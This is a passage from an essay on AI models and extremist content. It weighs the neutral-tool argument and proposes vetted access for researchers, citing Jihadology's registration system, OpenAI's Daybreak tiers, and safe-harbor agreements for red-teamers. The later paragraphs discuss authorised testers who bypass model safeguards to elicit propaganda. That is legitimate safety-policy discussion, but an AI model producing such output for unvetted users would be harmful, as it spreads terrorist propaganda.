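This argument is much weaker for calls to violence. Punishment comes after the harm, and someone who expects to die in an attack has little reason to fear being punished. The comparison with a pen doesn't help, since Flora was describing what the censors can classify, not what a company should build. A manufacturer can be right to put a guard on a saw even if the law punishes people who misuse saws.

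The neutral approach is most convincing when a model is only doing a word processor's job, such as fixing the margins of a pasted text. But unlike a word processor, a model can understand the text, so even then it shouldn't treat a plan for an attack like a harmless document.

### Vetted access

Researchers who need more than a public chatbot will give them could apply for special access. Jihadology, a website that collects jihadist propaganda for study, adopted a system like this. Tech Against Terrorism (2019) announced that the site would restrict its primary sources to people from academic, governmental, journalistic or humanitarian institutions, while leaving its analysis open to everyone. Others could apply individually. Jihadology's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes controlling access through approved email domains and manual checks. Visitors who haven't registered see only the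 title and date of a protected entry.

This division is close to the one the free-standing-text test produces, with explanations for everyone and propaganda for very few. It also shows the weakness of vetting, since a university email address shows where someone studies or works but not why they want a video. A freelance journalist with a serious project may have to wait while a first-year student gets in automatically. *The Case of Jihadology and the Securitization of Academia*, by the site's founder, discusses the site's dealings with governments and technology companies. Its title suggests another drawback, that officials may come to treat scholarship as a security problem.

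AI companies already vet users in other fields. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, its Daybreak service began offering approved cybersecurity defenders two levels of access for explicitly authorised work in August 2026. Extremism has had less attention. Heath found that none of the main risk frameworks from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind treats terrorism as a separate risk area, which may be one reason why terrorism research has no obvious equivalent to Daybreak.

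Safety testers have the strongest claim to such access. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) points out that usage policies generally forbid people to elicit harmful output, including output that would be legal. A tester acting in good faith could therefore lose their account for finding a fault the company ought to know about. Anthropic now lets people bypass its safeguards if it has authorised them first. In January 2026 the security company HackerOne launched a standard agreement that companies can use to authorise and protect good-faith testers, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026).

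A company can promise not to suspend or sue a tester, but that promise doesn't protect the tester from criminal law, so a tester in New Zealand would still need an exemption from the Classification Office. The company would also have to store the results securely, since successful tests produce propaganda.

Vetted access therefore works better alongside the free-standing-text test than in place of it. It suits the few people who need a model to produce dangerous text, mainly safety testers and some filter developers. Historians, teachers and reporters rarely need that, and they shouldn't have to prove who they are to get an explanation of a manifesto.
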